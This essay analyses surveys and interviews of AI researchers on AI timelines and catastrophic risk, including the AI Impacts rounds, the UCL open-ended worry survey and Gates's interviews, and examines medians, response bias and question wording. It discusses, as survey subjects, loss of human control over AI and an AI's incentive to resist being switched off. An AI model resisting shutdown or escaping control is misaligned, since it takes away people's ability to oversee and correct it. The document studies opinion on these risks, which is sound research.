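That survey was the first of four by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Her team avoids Etzioni's complaint by writing to people who published at particular conferences or in particular journals in the previous year, so it doesn't have to decide who counts as an expert. In 2016 and 2022 the team used two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal.

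Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), describe the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. For 2023 they collected 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded. They offered everyone $50 or an equal donation, after a trial showed that payment increased replies.

AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business news site Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Portfolio adds that the sample probably contains too few researchers from frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

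The surveys ask researchers when they expect machines to reach two milestones. The first is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The second is when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.

| Round | Responses analysed | Response rate | Even odds of HLMI | Even odds for all occupations | Median chance of extinction or severe disempowerment |
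|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | Not asked |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The last column gives answers to the most general of several questions about catastrophe. Everyone in the 2023 round first divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each person received one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

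| What AI Impacts asked about in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad long-run effect, assuming HLMI exists | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment caused by AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, caused by our inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| The same, caused by AI within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

These answers are inconsistent. The people who considered only loss of control gave the higher median, but losing control of AI is only one way it could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be likelier than all the ways combined. Chance may explain part of the small gap between 51% and 47%, but the 2022 medians had the same pattern. Perhaps naming a cause makes the catastrophe easier to imagine.

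In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace reasons that people who put the risk at 5% or more within a century must put it at least that high for all time. By the same logic, a 10% risk from loss of control implies an overall risk of at least 10%, but the people asked about overall risk put it at 5%. The figures are therefore good evidence that the typical respondent doesn't consider the danger negligible, but poor evidence for choosing between 5% and 10%.

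### Means, medians and a median that doubled

The mean answer to the general question in 2023 was about 16%, more than three times the median. To see how this can happen, take ten researchers who give the following invented answers:

0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50%, 70%

The two middle answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3%. The two highest answers account for 120 of those 163 points, and the mean of the other eight is 5.4%. If the most worried person went from 70% to 95%, the mean would rise to 18.8% and the median would stay at 5%.

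Both numbers are correct. The median is the middle researcher's answer, while very worried researchers pull the mean up. A newspaper that says "researchers put the risk at 16%" is reporting a view that almost nobody in the example holds.

Some researchers do give high probabilities. VentureBeat quotes the 2023 finding that one in ten participants gave at least a 25% chance to outcomes in the range of human extinction. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 26% gave at least 25% on the three extinction questions combined. The difference may not reflect growing worry, because the 2023 figure appears to come from the question about long-run effects, which drew lower answers than the extinction questions in the same round.

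The median for the general question doubled from 5% to 10%, and its mean rose to 18.3%, but opinion changed less than the doubling suggests. People like round numbers, so the median tends to stay at 5% until about half the respondents give 10% or more, and then it jumps. The share giving at least 10%, averaged over the three extinction questions, was about 47% in 2023 and 51% in 2024, so a shift of about one researcher in 25 was enough to move the median. The same jump appears between questions in the 2023 table, where the only question with a median of 10% is the one on which 51% gave at least 10%.

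### What the same researchers make of the warnings

A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% or 10% may still think that much of the public alarm is hype. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research. Of these respondents, 44% answered "to a large extent" and another 11% answered "almost entirely", while 17% chose "not much" or "hardly at all".

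Respondents also read a summary of Russell's version of the King Midas problem. Of the respondents, 54% called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, though they didn't generally think it more valuable to work on today. These views are consistent with each other, but they differ from those of both the typical safety advocate and the typical sceptic.

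Respondents agree most that society should give AI safety research a higher priority. The share who said so rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. They were divided in 2024 on which pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. Support for "much slower" progress grew from 5% to 9% in a year but remains low, even though the group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 10%.

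Researchers' most common worries are more ordinary than extinction. In 2024, 83% of respondents to one survey thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% thought the same of a powerful AI with the wrong goals. In another survey, of more than 4,000 researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. These results don't contradict the extinction estimates, because someone can think a catastrophe has a 10% chance and still worry more about deepfakes, which they consider certain.

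The survey also asked about an argument for an intelligence explosion in which technological progress becomes more than ten times faster within five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave about even odds that the argument is broadly correct. But the median estimate of the chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession was only 10% within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), rising to 60% within thirty years. Most respondents seem to consider an explosion a serious possibility but not to expect one.

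### Dates that move with the question

The dates are less stable than the probabilities. The 2024 respondents put a 50% chance on machines being able to do every task (HLMI) by 2042, and on the automation of all occupations by 2098. The 56-year gap is surprising because jobs are made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job. A sceptic and a safety advocate could each support their view with a date from this survey.

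In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) suggest several explanations but say they don't know which is right. The HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, and the occupations question doesn't. The occupations question also comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other particular jobs, and thinking through real jobs may make full automation seem further off. People may also imagine physical work when they read "occupation", or forget that the question is about what machines could do and instead estimate when employers would use them.

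Even the form of the question affects the answers. AI Impacts asked half the respondents how many years it would take for the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to reach 10%, 50% or 90%, and asked the other half how likely HLMI was within fixed numbers of years. In 2023, the first group's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while the second group's put it 34 years away, in 2057.

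AI Impacts then combines these answers into one date. If a respondent gives a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080, the team fits a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through the three points. It does the same for every other respondent, averages the curves and finds the year at which the average passes 50%. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement. The 2042 date therefore depends partly on the method, and may not match the date a typical respondent would give.

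One of the respondents' forecasts may have been much too late. In 2023 they expected AI to need 22 more years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals, but OpenAI released its AI-generated manuscripts less than three years later. If those journals accept even a few, the forecast was off by nearly two decades. That one milestone wouldn't establish whether researchers also expect HLMI too late, let alone whether they are wrong about extinction.

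Only the direction of change is consistent across question types. Between 2022 and 2024, the HLMI date moved 18 years closer and the occupations date moved 66 years closer. Even when respondents are inconsistent, their answers can still show that expectations have shifted, provided AI Impacts asks each group the same questions in the same way.

### The people who did not answer

About nine in ten of the people invited in 2024 didn't reply. Arithmetic alone can't say what they think. The three extinction questions drew 1,489 answers, and 51% of those, or about 759 people, gave at least 10%. If everyone else among the 19,874 people invited would have given less than 10%, the true share is

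759 / 19,874 ≈ 4%

If everyone else would have given at least 10%, it is

(759 + 18,385) / 19,874 ≈ 96%

So the survey by itself is compatible with almost any level of concern, but either end of the range would require people's opinions to determine almost perfectly whether they reply. Some of those 19,874 people were invited by mistake. If they were as common among the invitations as among the replies, removing them would change the range only to about 5% to 95%.

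A better way to think about it is to ask how strong the bias would have to be. Suppose worried researchers, meaning those who would give at least 10%, are *k* times as likely to reply as the others. If their true share is *q*, their share of the replies is

*kq* / (*kq* + 1 − *q*)

For this to equal 51%, *k* must be about 1.6 if the true share is 40%, about 3 if it is 25%, and more than 9 if it is 10%. A sceptic who says hardly any AI researchers are worried has to believe that the few who are worried answer surveys many times as often as their colleagues.

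AI Impacts has reasons to think the bias is much smaller than that, mostly from the 2023 round. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and didn't mention risk. About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything, but they could see at most three pages of questions, and extinction came up only on the third. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions. In 2022 the completion rate was only 73%, and only 149 people answered the general extinction question, so that round deserves less weight.

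AI Impacts also looked up information about people who hadn't replied. Women were 66% as likely to take part as the average researcher, and they tended to expect less extreme outcomes in either direction. If opinion affected participation about as much as gender did, and in the direction sceptics suspect, the true share would be about 40% rather than 51%. People who took their first degree in Asia were also less likely to reply, and they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment, so their lower response rate pulls the result down.

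Its best evidence comes from people who had hardly thought about the subject. Anyone who took the survey out of a passion for AI safety would presumably say they had thought some about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Grace found that respondents who had thought about these effects only "a little" or "very little" had a median of 5%, the same as the whole group. Only about 10% of respondents described the subject as a particular interest.

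This deals well with an excess of enthusiasts, but less well with an absence of people who think the exercise is silly, since they may not have thought much about the subject either. Grace knows of a few researchers who refuse to take part because of their opinions. A tiny informal poll suggested that such people might make up 10% of non-respondents, though she doubts that the figure is so high.

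Suppose all those refusers would have answered 0% and the other non-respondents resemble the people who replied. In 2023, the share who gave at least 5% to an extremely bad outcome would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would still be 5%. In 2024, the share who gave at least 10% to extinction or disempowerment would fall from 51% to about 46%, and the median would probably drop from 10% back to 5%. The claim that a typical AI researcher sees at least a 5% chance of catastrophe is therefore fairly robust, but correcting for a modest bias could lower the newer headline figure of 10%.

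### Objections to the questions and the money

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist and former president of the AAAI, objected that many of the questions reflect the viewpoint of people who already worry about existential risk. The question about long-run effects does ask all respondents, even those who think HLMI is a fantasy, to assume that it will exist, and the only example given of an extremely bad effect is extinction.

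Grace's replies partly address this criticism. Her team tested the questions on researchers who thought aloud as they answered, and varied the wording to see how much it affected the answers. Half the respondents in 2023 also saw questions about everyday harms, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. And the three extinction questions don't require respondents to assume HLMI, so a researcher who considers it impossible can answer zero. A larger share of respondents gave worried answers to these questions than to the one with the assumption. If the assumption were inflating the results, we would expect the opposite.

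A deeper version of the objection is that asking for a percentage at all makes a remote possibility seem like a serious one. An experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues with college graduates gives this some support. When the researchers first gave examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", people's estimates of existential risk from AI fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. A fall of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

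Grace answers that a person who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. This kind of rounding also couldn't explain all the people who gave 10% or 50%. She adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers, although people who find the risk plausible are also more likely to keep thinking about it. As far as she knows, only one study has found the effect. AI Impacts could easily settle the question by giving half of its next respondents the lightning example.

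Critics also object to the funding. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which paid for the 2022 and 2023 surveys, both support work on AI safety, and Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism. Grace replies that this kind of research attracts funding easily, so she has little reason to please any particular donor. She adds that much of the money goes to respondents, and that it would be odd to spend $100,000 on reducing bias and then reintroduce it. The team registered its plan for the 2023 analysis in advance and released the questions and anonymised answers, so critics can redo the calculations. But they can't tell from the data what a team with different donors would have asked, which is closer to Dietterich's complaint.

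Grace herself points out that the questions combine extinction with "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so nobody can tell how much of the 5% or 10% refers to everyone dying. The press often ignores this. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, and she suspects that the share for literal extinction is low. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns about superintelligence, cites the survey as giving a median chance of about 10% that AI "kills us all". A sceptic could fairly say that this exaggerates the survey's finding, whatever the actual risk is.

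### Other groups, other numbers

Estimates are much lower when the question is narrower and the respondents are expert forecasters. In 2022 Karger and colleagues asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, for the chance that AI makes humanity extinct by 2100. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. The deadline and the restriction to extinction partly explain why these figures are lower than those from AI Impacts, but they can't explain why the superforecasters' median was about an eighth of the AI experts', since both groups answered the same question. Nobody can yet say whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting matters more here.

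Forecasters and experts are closer together on dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports answers collected in April and May 2026 from a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. The median panellist gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The survey defines AGI as outperforming a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That sounds easier than doing every task better than people, yet the panel gave a later date than the 2042 that AI Impacts obtained for HLMI more than a year earlier. Allowing for the chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century would make the panel's date later still. Portfolio also notes that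 the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do, which gives some support to the charge that executives exaggerate, or are at least unusually optimistic about their own products.

At the other extreme, 59 leaders in AI safety gave a median probability of 25% for an existential catastrophe. They have probably studied the question more than almost anyone else. But they chose their careers largely because they thought the risk was high, and people who think it negligible choose other careers, so their median can't be taken as the median for the whole field.

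Smaller surveys from autumn 2026 mostly show how divided people are. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that Cybernews, a technology news site, asked 103 AI researchers in October. More than four in ten put the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10% or higher. That is close to the AI Impacts result, but with so few people the share could easily be off by ten points. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* adds that about 22% said AGI already exists, while 52% said reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Cybernews had defined AGI for them, so the disagreement isn't only about what the term means.

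The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance that AI causes extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the chance between 60% and 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and some said that nobody knows enough to give a number. Surveys that report only a median can't represent that last group well.

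*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study of 272 experts from several countries. In a Delphi study, participants usually answer, see how the rest of the group answered, and then can revise their answers. This one is about which risks deserve priority, so its results don't translate into a P(doom). A risk can deserve priority because it is likely, because it would be terrible, or because we could do something about it. Seeing other people's answers can correct misunderstandings that a one-off survey would leave in place, but it can also pull people towards the majority, so agreement at the end is weaker evidence than the same agreement among people who answered independently.

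Researchers have also asked 241 language models the extinction question. These models are trained on text that includes the surveys and press coverage of them, so a model that answers "10%" may only be repeating what AI Impacts found.

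## Surveys that ask researchers what worries them

A team at University College London (UCL) found that only 3% of AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object that surveys like those of AI Impacts treat researchers as forecasters and ask for the probability of a catastrophe chosen by the survey's designers. They think this hides how varied and uncertain researchers' opinions are. Their survey asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let respondents write their own answers.

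The blank box addresses part of Dietterich's complaint, since a question that doesn't mention extinction can't suggest it to respondents. But each person names only one worry, so we can't tell how strong it is or how close their second-biggest worry came.

### Who answered

The team gathered 43,325 AI-related articles posted on the preprint site arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. It picked 99,516 of their authors at random and emailed them in June and July 2024, without offering payment. This group was broader than AI Impacts' because it included scientists who use AI as a tool in other fields and social scientists who study its effects. Most respondents (77%) worked in universities or research organisations. They came from 92 countries, but the survey was only in English.

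| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Completed it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

The paper's 7.6% response rate counts everyone who started the survey. About 96% of the people UCL invited never answered the question that produced the 3% figure. Low response is therefore at least as strong a reason to doubt that figure as to doubt the AI Impacts results, where nine in ten people ignored the invitation.

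Still, the bias would have to be large to change the picture much. Suppose existential risk is really the main worry of 10% of researchers. Those researchers would have to be about a third as likely to answer as everyone else to produce UCL's figure of 3.4%. O'Donovan and colleagues assume that people who find such questions interesting were more likely to reply, but nobody knows whether those people worry about extinction more or less than their colleagues.

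### How 3,718 answers became 3%

The team had to turn 3,718 pieces of free text into a table. It tried software that groups texts by topic, found it unhelpful and sorted the answers by hand. One researcher read a tenth of them and proposed 65 categories. After discussion the team settled on 51 codes and gave each answer up to three of them. These are some of the results:

| Code | What it covers | Share of answers |
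|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Intentional harm by criminals or others | 10.6% |
| Misuse | Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | False or misleading content | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | Replacement of human workers | 7.1% |
| Public understanding | Non-experts misunderstanding AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | Exaggerated claims about AI | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | Keeping AI in line with human values | 4.0% |
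| Existential risk | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | Superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Safety | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe | 1.6% |
| Nothing | No worries about AI | 1.4% |
| Disempowerment | Loss of human agency or meaning | 1.0% |
| Slowing progress | AI research stalling | 1.0% |

About 394 researchers named malicious use as a concern, 190 named hype and 126 named existential risk. More researchers worried about hype than about existential risk, though neither group was large.

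The 3.4% depends on where the team drew the line around existential risk. Someone who wrote that "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety" went under unspecified safety. Someone who feared the eventual disempowerment of humans went under disempowerment, although AI Impacts counts severe and permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe on a par with extinction. If we add the four neighbouring codes to existential risk, we get

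3.4% + 4.0% + 2.0% + 1.6% + 1.0% = 12.0%

The 12% total is a maximum because one answer could receive several codes. For example, an answer saying that a misaligned superintelligence would kill us all might have received three of the five codes and been counted three times. If every answer in this group had three codes, the share would be only 4%, so the true share lies between 4% and 12%.

Another group of codes suggests that it is nearer the top. The codes for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and the paper reports that nearly 25% of answers carried at least one of them, so double counting added only about two percentage points. If the five codes above overlap to a similar degree, they cover about 11% of answers. They may well overlap more, since alignment and existential risk are often mentioned together.

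Not everyone in that 11% or 12% was afraid of a machine takeover. One answer under advanced AI was, in full, "I think the most interesting one is AGI." And some people who fear an enormous catastrophe will appear under malicious use instead. When reporters for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) asked AI leaders in private which risk worried them most, almost all named a killer pathogen that somebody makes with AI's help. That is an anecdote about executives and engineers, not a survey, but a researcher who gave UCL the same answer would probably have been counted under malicious use, even if she expected the pathogen to kill most of humanity.

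A sceptic can also widen a category by combining hype, public misunderstanding of AI and the habit of attributing human traits to it (0.5%). Together these add up to at most 11.0%, nearly the same as the wide version of existential risk. Not every answer under hype is a complaint about extinction warnings. The paper's example is from someone annoyed that people either overhype AI or "see it as an evil in and of itself", an objection to overselling AI as much as to alarm about it.

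The order of the list also depends on how the categories are drawn. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, notes that existential risk did not reach the top ten. If it were a single broad category, it might come first, ahead of malicious use. But merging malicious use with misuse could then have raised that category to 20.5% and put existential risk second. The paper also doesn't report how often two people coding the same answer agreed, so it is hard to know how many answers a different reader would have categorized differently.

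Karanam, who did most of the coding, subtitled the article "Our survey suggests not". But nobody asked the researchers whether existential risk concerned them, and those whose main worry was something else may still have been concerned about it. Karanam admits that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group wrote about controlling or aligning future AI.

In this survey, very few researchers named human extinction when they could give only one worry and nobody suggested an answer. This is good evidence against the claim that the field is preoccupied with doom, but it doesn't show that the other 97% consider the danger negligible.

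### A ranking and a probability

The 3% is compatible with the 10% median that AI Impacts found about five months later, because UCL asked people to rank their worries and AI Impacts asked how likely one particular disaster was.

If ten researchers each see a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, their median estimate is 10%, whatever worries them most. Nine of them might worry more about AI spreading lies, which they are certain is already happening, so only one would name existential risk as the top worry. If that researcher also came to worry more about lies, nobody would name existential risk, but the median would still be 10%.

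The real figures imply something similar. In the AI Impacts survey, 51% of answers put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, whereas at most 12% of answers in UCL's survey fell under the five codes. If the two groups of researchers are alike, at least three-quarters of those who put the chance at 10% or more would name a different worry first.

A safety advocate may find this absurd, since a 10% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 800 million, which is hard to weigh against fake news. But most people worry about what is close rather than in proportion to expected losses, and the AI Impacts respondents didn't expect a 50% chance of HLMI until 2042. Some may also have been thinking of a gradual loss of control when they gave a percentage, and then written about jobs or the power of large companies when asked what worried them.

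Many researchers may also not quite believe their own 10% estimate, since giving it in a survey committed them to nothing. Sceptics could fairly cite the UCL result as evidence for this, which would be a better use of it than claiming that researchers see no danger. But the result isn't conclusive, because people can believe a risk is real and still worry more about immediate problems. Many smokers, for example, accept the figures on lung cancer but worry more about paying the rent.

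The list changes again when experts are asked how severe the harms would be. The Delphi study put this question to 272 experts, who answered anonymously over three rounds (University of Queensland, 2026). MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists the five harms they expected to be most severe over the next five years: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, centralisation of power, and false information. Only false information clearly matches one of UCL's most common answers. Job losses, fourth on UCL's list, are not among the five.

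The Cybernews poll asked the same people how likely a catastrophe was this century and which danger would be greatest over the next ten years. More than four in ten saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, but Playtech reports that only 20.4%, or 21 people, named misaligned AI as the greatest danger. Another 37.9% chose misuse by people, and 28.2% chose structural effects such as economic disruption or the concentration of power. So at least about half of those who saw a 10% or greater chance of catastrophe chose a danger other than misalignment. The different time periods explain some of this, as does Cybernews's decision to count biological weapons as misuse.

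The survey received only 103 answers, so the gap between structural effects and misalignment could easily be chance, though the lead of misuse over misalignment is probably real. Neither Playtech nor Alliancy reports how many people Cybernews invited. The timing may also have affected the answers, since the resignation at Anthropic and the warnings that followed had been in the news for weeks.

For the same reasons, the difference between the 20.4% and UCL's 3.4% doesn't show that fear of rogue AI has grown sixfold in two years. UCL divided the answers among 51 codes, while Cybernews used a few broad groups, and broad groups produce bigger percentages.

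Cybernews also asked whether a self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible, 33% somewhat plausible, and 8% not at all plausible. Nearly half still expected AI's long-run effect on humanity to be good. 39% wanted frontier development to slow down, and another 16% wanted it temporarily suspended. The combined 55% is well above the 34% who preferred a slower pace in the 2024 AI Impacts round, but the questions differed, and a sample of 103 people is weak evidence of a trend.

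### Researchers and the public

If the warnings came mainly from ignorance of how AI works, we would expect researchers to see much less risk than the public does. Surveys that compare the two groups mostly find a different gap.

In the UCL survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, and 9% thought the risks were greater. When Britain's Office for National Statistics asked the public in 2023, the figures were 57% and 28%. Fewer than 1% of researchers said AI could have no positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But when both groups chose from a list of possible harms, their top three were the same: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

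O'Donovan and colleagues had expected researchers and the public to differ more over risk. They warn against reading the comparison too precisely, since they surveyed researchers around the world in 2024, while the statistics office surveyed British adults in 2023. But researchers based in Britain answered much like the rest, so nationality is unlikely to explain the difference over benefits.

The communication researcher Luye Bao and two colleagues found much the same in the United States. They sorted 2,352 AI scientists and a sample of the public into five groups according to how much risk and benefit each person saw in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues report the shares:

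| Group | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

These labels describe attitudes to AI itself, so a "sceptical" person here isn't someone who doubts the extinction warnings. The largest group of scientists saw both high risks and high benefits, a view that is easy to lose in a debate between enthusiasts and alarmists. The same method had already turned up a range of attitudes among 2,700 American adults in an earlier survey by Bao, Krause and colleagues, in *Whose AI?*

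The comparison with scientists was published in 2025, but its data may be older. A chapter of the dissertation *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence* (Bao, 2022) has almost the same title as the 2025 paper and reports the same kind of analysis. If both used the same data, the scientists answered before the release of ChatGPT. The dissertation found that scientists and the public saw similar levels of risk in AI, but scientists saw more benefit.

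*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report, compared the views of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life and 15% were more concerned than excited. The public's figures were 11% and 51%, according to eWeek. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) reports that 56% of experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Both groups, however, wanted more personal control over AI and doubted that regulation would go far enough.

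Pew drew its experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, some of them on business, policy or ethics, and included only people living in the United States. It did not weight their answers to match a larger population, and it cautions that the results represent only the people who responded. Conference speakers with careers in AI also have personal reasons to be excited about it.

People can be excited about AI and still think it has a high chance of causing extinction. Clark of Anthropic, for example, wants to build a technology that he considers dangerous. The surveys by UCL, Bao and Pew cover AI's effects in general, so they don't show whether the public and researchers agree about extinction. They do weaken the argument that people lose their fear of AI once they understand it. The experts are more hopeful than the public, but some of them were presumably hopeful before they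 chose the field.

### Belief in AGI and worry about hype

Researchers who doubt that AGI is inevitable are more likely to worry about hype. When the UCL team asked whether AGI is inevitable, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. Of those who disagreed, 10% named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who agreed. Those who disagreed therefore gave nearly half of all the answers about hype, though they were only about a quarter of respondents. This makes sense, because someone who thinks AGI may never arrive will see much of what companies promise and safety advocates fear as exaggeration.

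The split over existential risk and alignment ran the other way, though few in either group named it, with 5% of those who agreed that AGI is inevitable doing so and 1% of those who disagreed. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 29% of respondents wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, while four in ten did not. Researchers who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely than the others to want this speed.

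Researchers at companies were more likely than others to name hype as a concern (7% against 4%) and to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. This is some evidence against the idea that the whole industry is promoting fear to sell products, though the survey covers firms of every kind, and the people who answer surveys seldom write the advertising.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. Their evidence is mainly that respondents worry about how others will use AI. But a researcher can worry about both fraud this year and superintelligence in 20 years. Half of the sample also called AGI inevitable, which fits poorly with the conclusion. However, the team did not define AGI or specify a date, so some of them may have meant something modest or very distant.

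An AAAI survey asked about the route to AGI. It was part of a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, including Etzioni, Dietterich and Russell. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Asked about priorities, 77% put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

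AAAI (2025) reports 475 respondents, about a fifth of them students and two-thirds in universities. They could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only slightly more than 55% answered those on reasoning, for example. The 76% may therefore also be a share of far fewer than 475 people. Of those who answered on reasoning, 62% thought symbolic methods, which use explicit rules and logic, would have to make up at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning. Researchers with that view will naturally doubt that bigger language models are enough. The panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so "current approaches" meant the methods of that time.

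The 76% supports the charge that companies exaggerate when they present AGI as a matter of more chips and data. It is weaker evidence that AGI is far away, because a new method could come soon. In the Cybernews poll, 68 of the 103 researchers said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 said that it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Those numbers add up to 122, so at least 19 researchers must have said both. A few may have contradicted themselves, but the others apparently expect the breakthrough within five years.

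## Interviews and surveys on why researchers disagree

In February and March 2022, before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates of Stanford interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. Gates chose 92 at random from submissions to the NeurIPS and ICML conferences and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, an early batch of 11 conversations, describes paid video calls of 40 to 60 minutes. The invitation didn't mention AI safety. Few people accepted it, and Gates thinks those who did were friendlier than most.

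### Objections in researchers' own words

Gates put two arguments to the researchers for why highly intelligent systems will be dangerous. The first was that these systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The second was that they will have a reason to stop people from switching them off or limiting them. Together, the two arguments make up most of the case for the second step of the extinction argument, that an AI's goals will differ from ours.

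At some point in the conversation, 55 researchers accepted the first argument, while 40 never did. For the second argument, 55 accepted it and 36 never did. But 58 people also said at some point that the first argument was wrong, so at least 18 must have both accepted and rejected it. Gates's team counted anyone who ever called an argument valid as accepting it, which gives 58% acceptance for the first argument. Counting anyone who ever rejected it as a sceptic would have given at most 39%.

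The website *Interviews*, where Gates published the results, lists the common objections. Some researchers expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of building AI, or to catch it in testing before release. Some said nobody would give a powerful system a goal that made it dangerous. Others pointed out that people's goals conflict too, and that we get by without perfect agreement. When asked about an AI's incentive to avoid being switched off, researchers usually replied that designers would avoid creating that incentive, or that people or other AI systems would monitor the system.

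These reasons are mostly predictions about what engineers will do, so a researcher who gives them can accept that a badly designed superintelligence would be dangerous and still expect competent people not to build one. Seventeen interviewees said they worried more about misuse, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

About 22% of the interviewees thought humanity would never build AGI, usually because they couldn't see current progress leading to it. This group was also less likely to accept either argument, which fits the split over AGI's inevitability in the UCL survey.

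The percentages are rough. Gates didn't ask everybody every question, and sometimes skipped one to avoid annoying a sceptic. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked all of that work. The interviews are better evidence of which objections researchers raise than of how many hold each one.

### Nine statements and 111 experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) turned objections like these into a questionnaire. He used Claude, Anthropic's language model, to extract the main objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then rewrote the top nine as statements that respondents could agree or disagree with. He defined AGI for respondents as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

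Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 responded. Most of those he invited had published at NeurIPS. He also wrote to about 100 doctoral students, about 20 of his LinkedIn connections, and researchers from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which funded his survey. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship.

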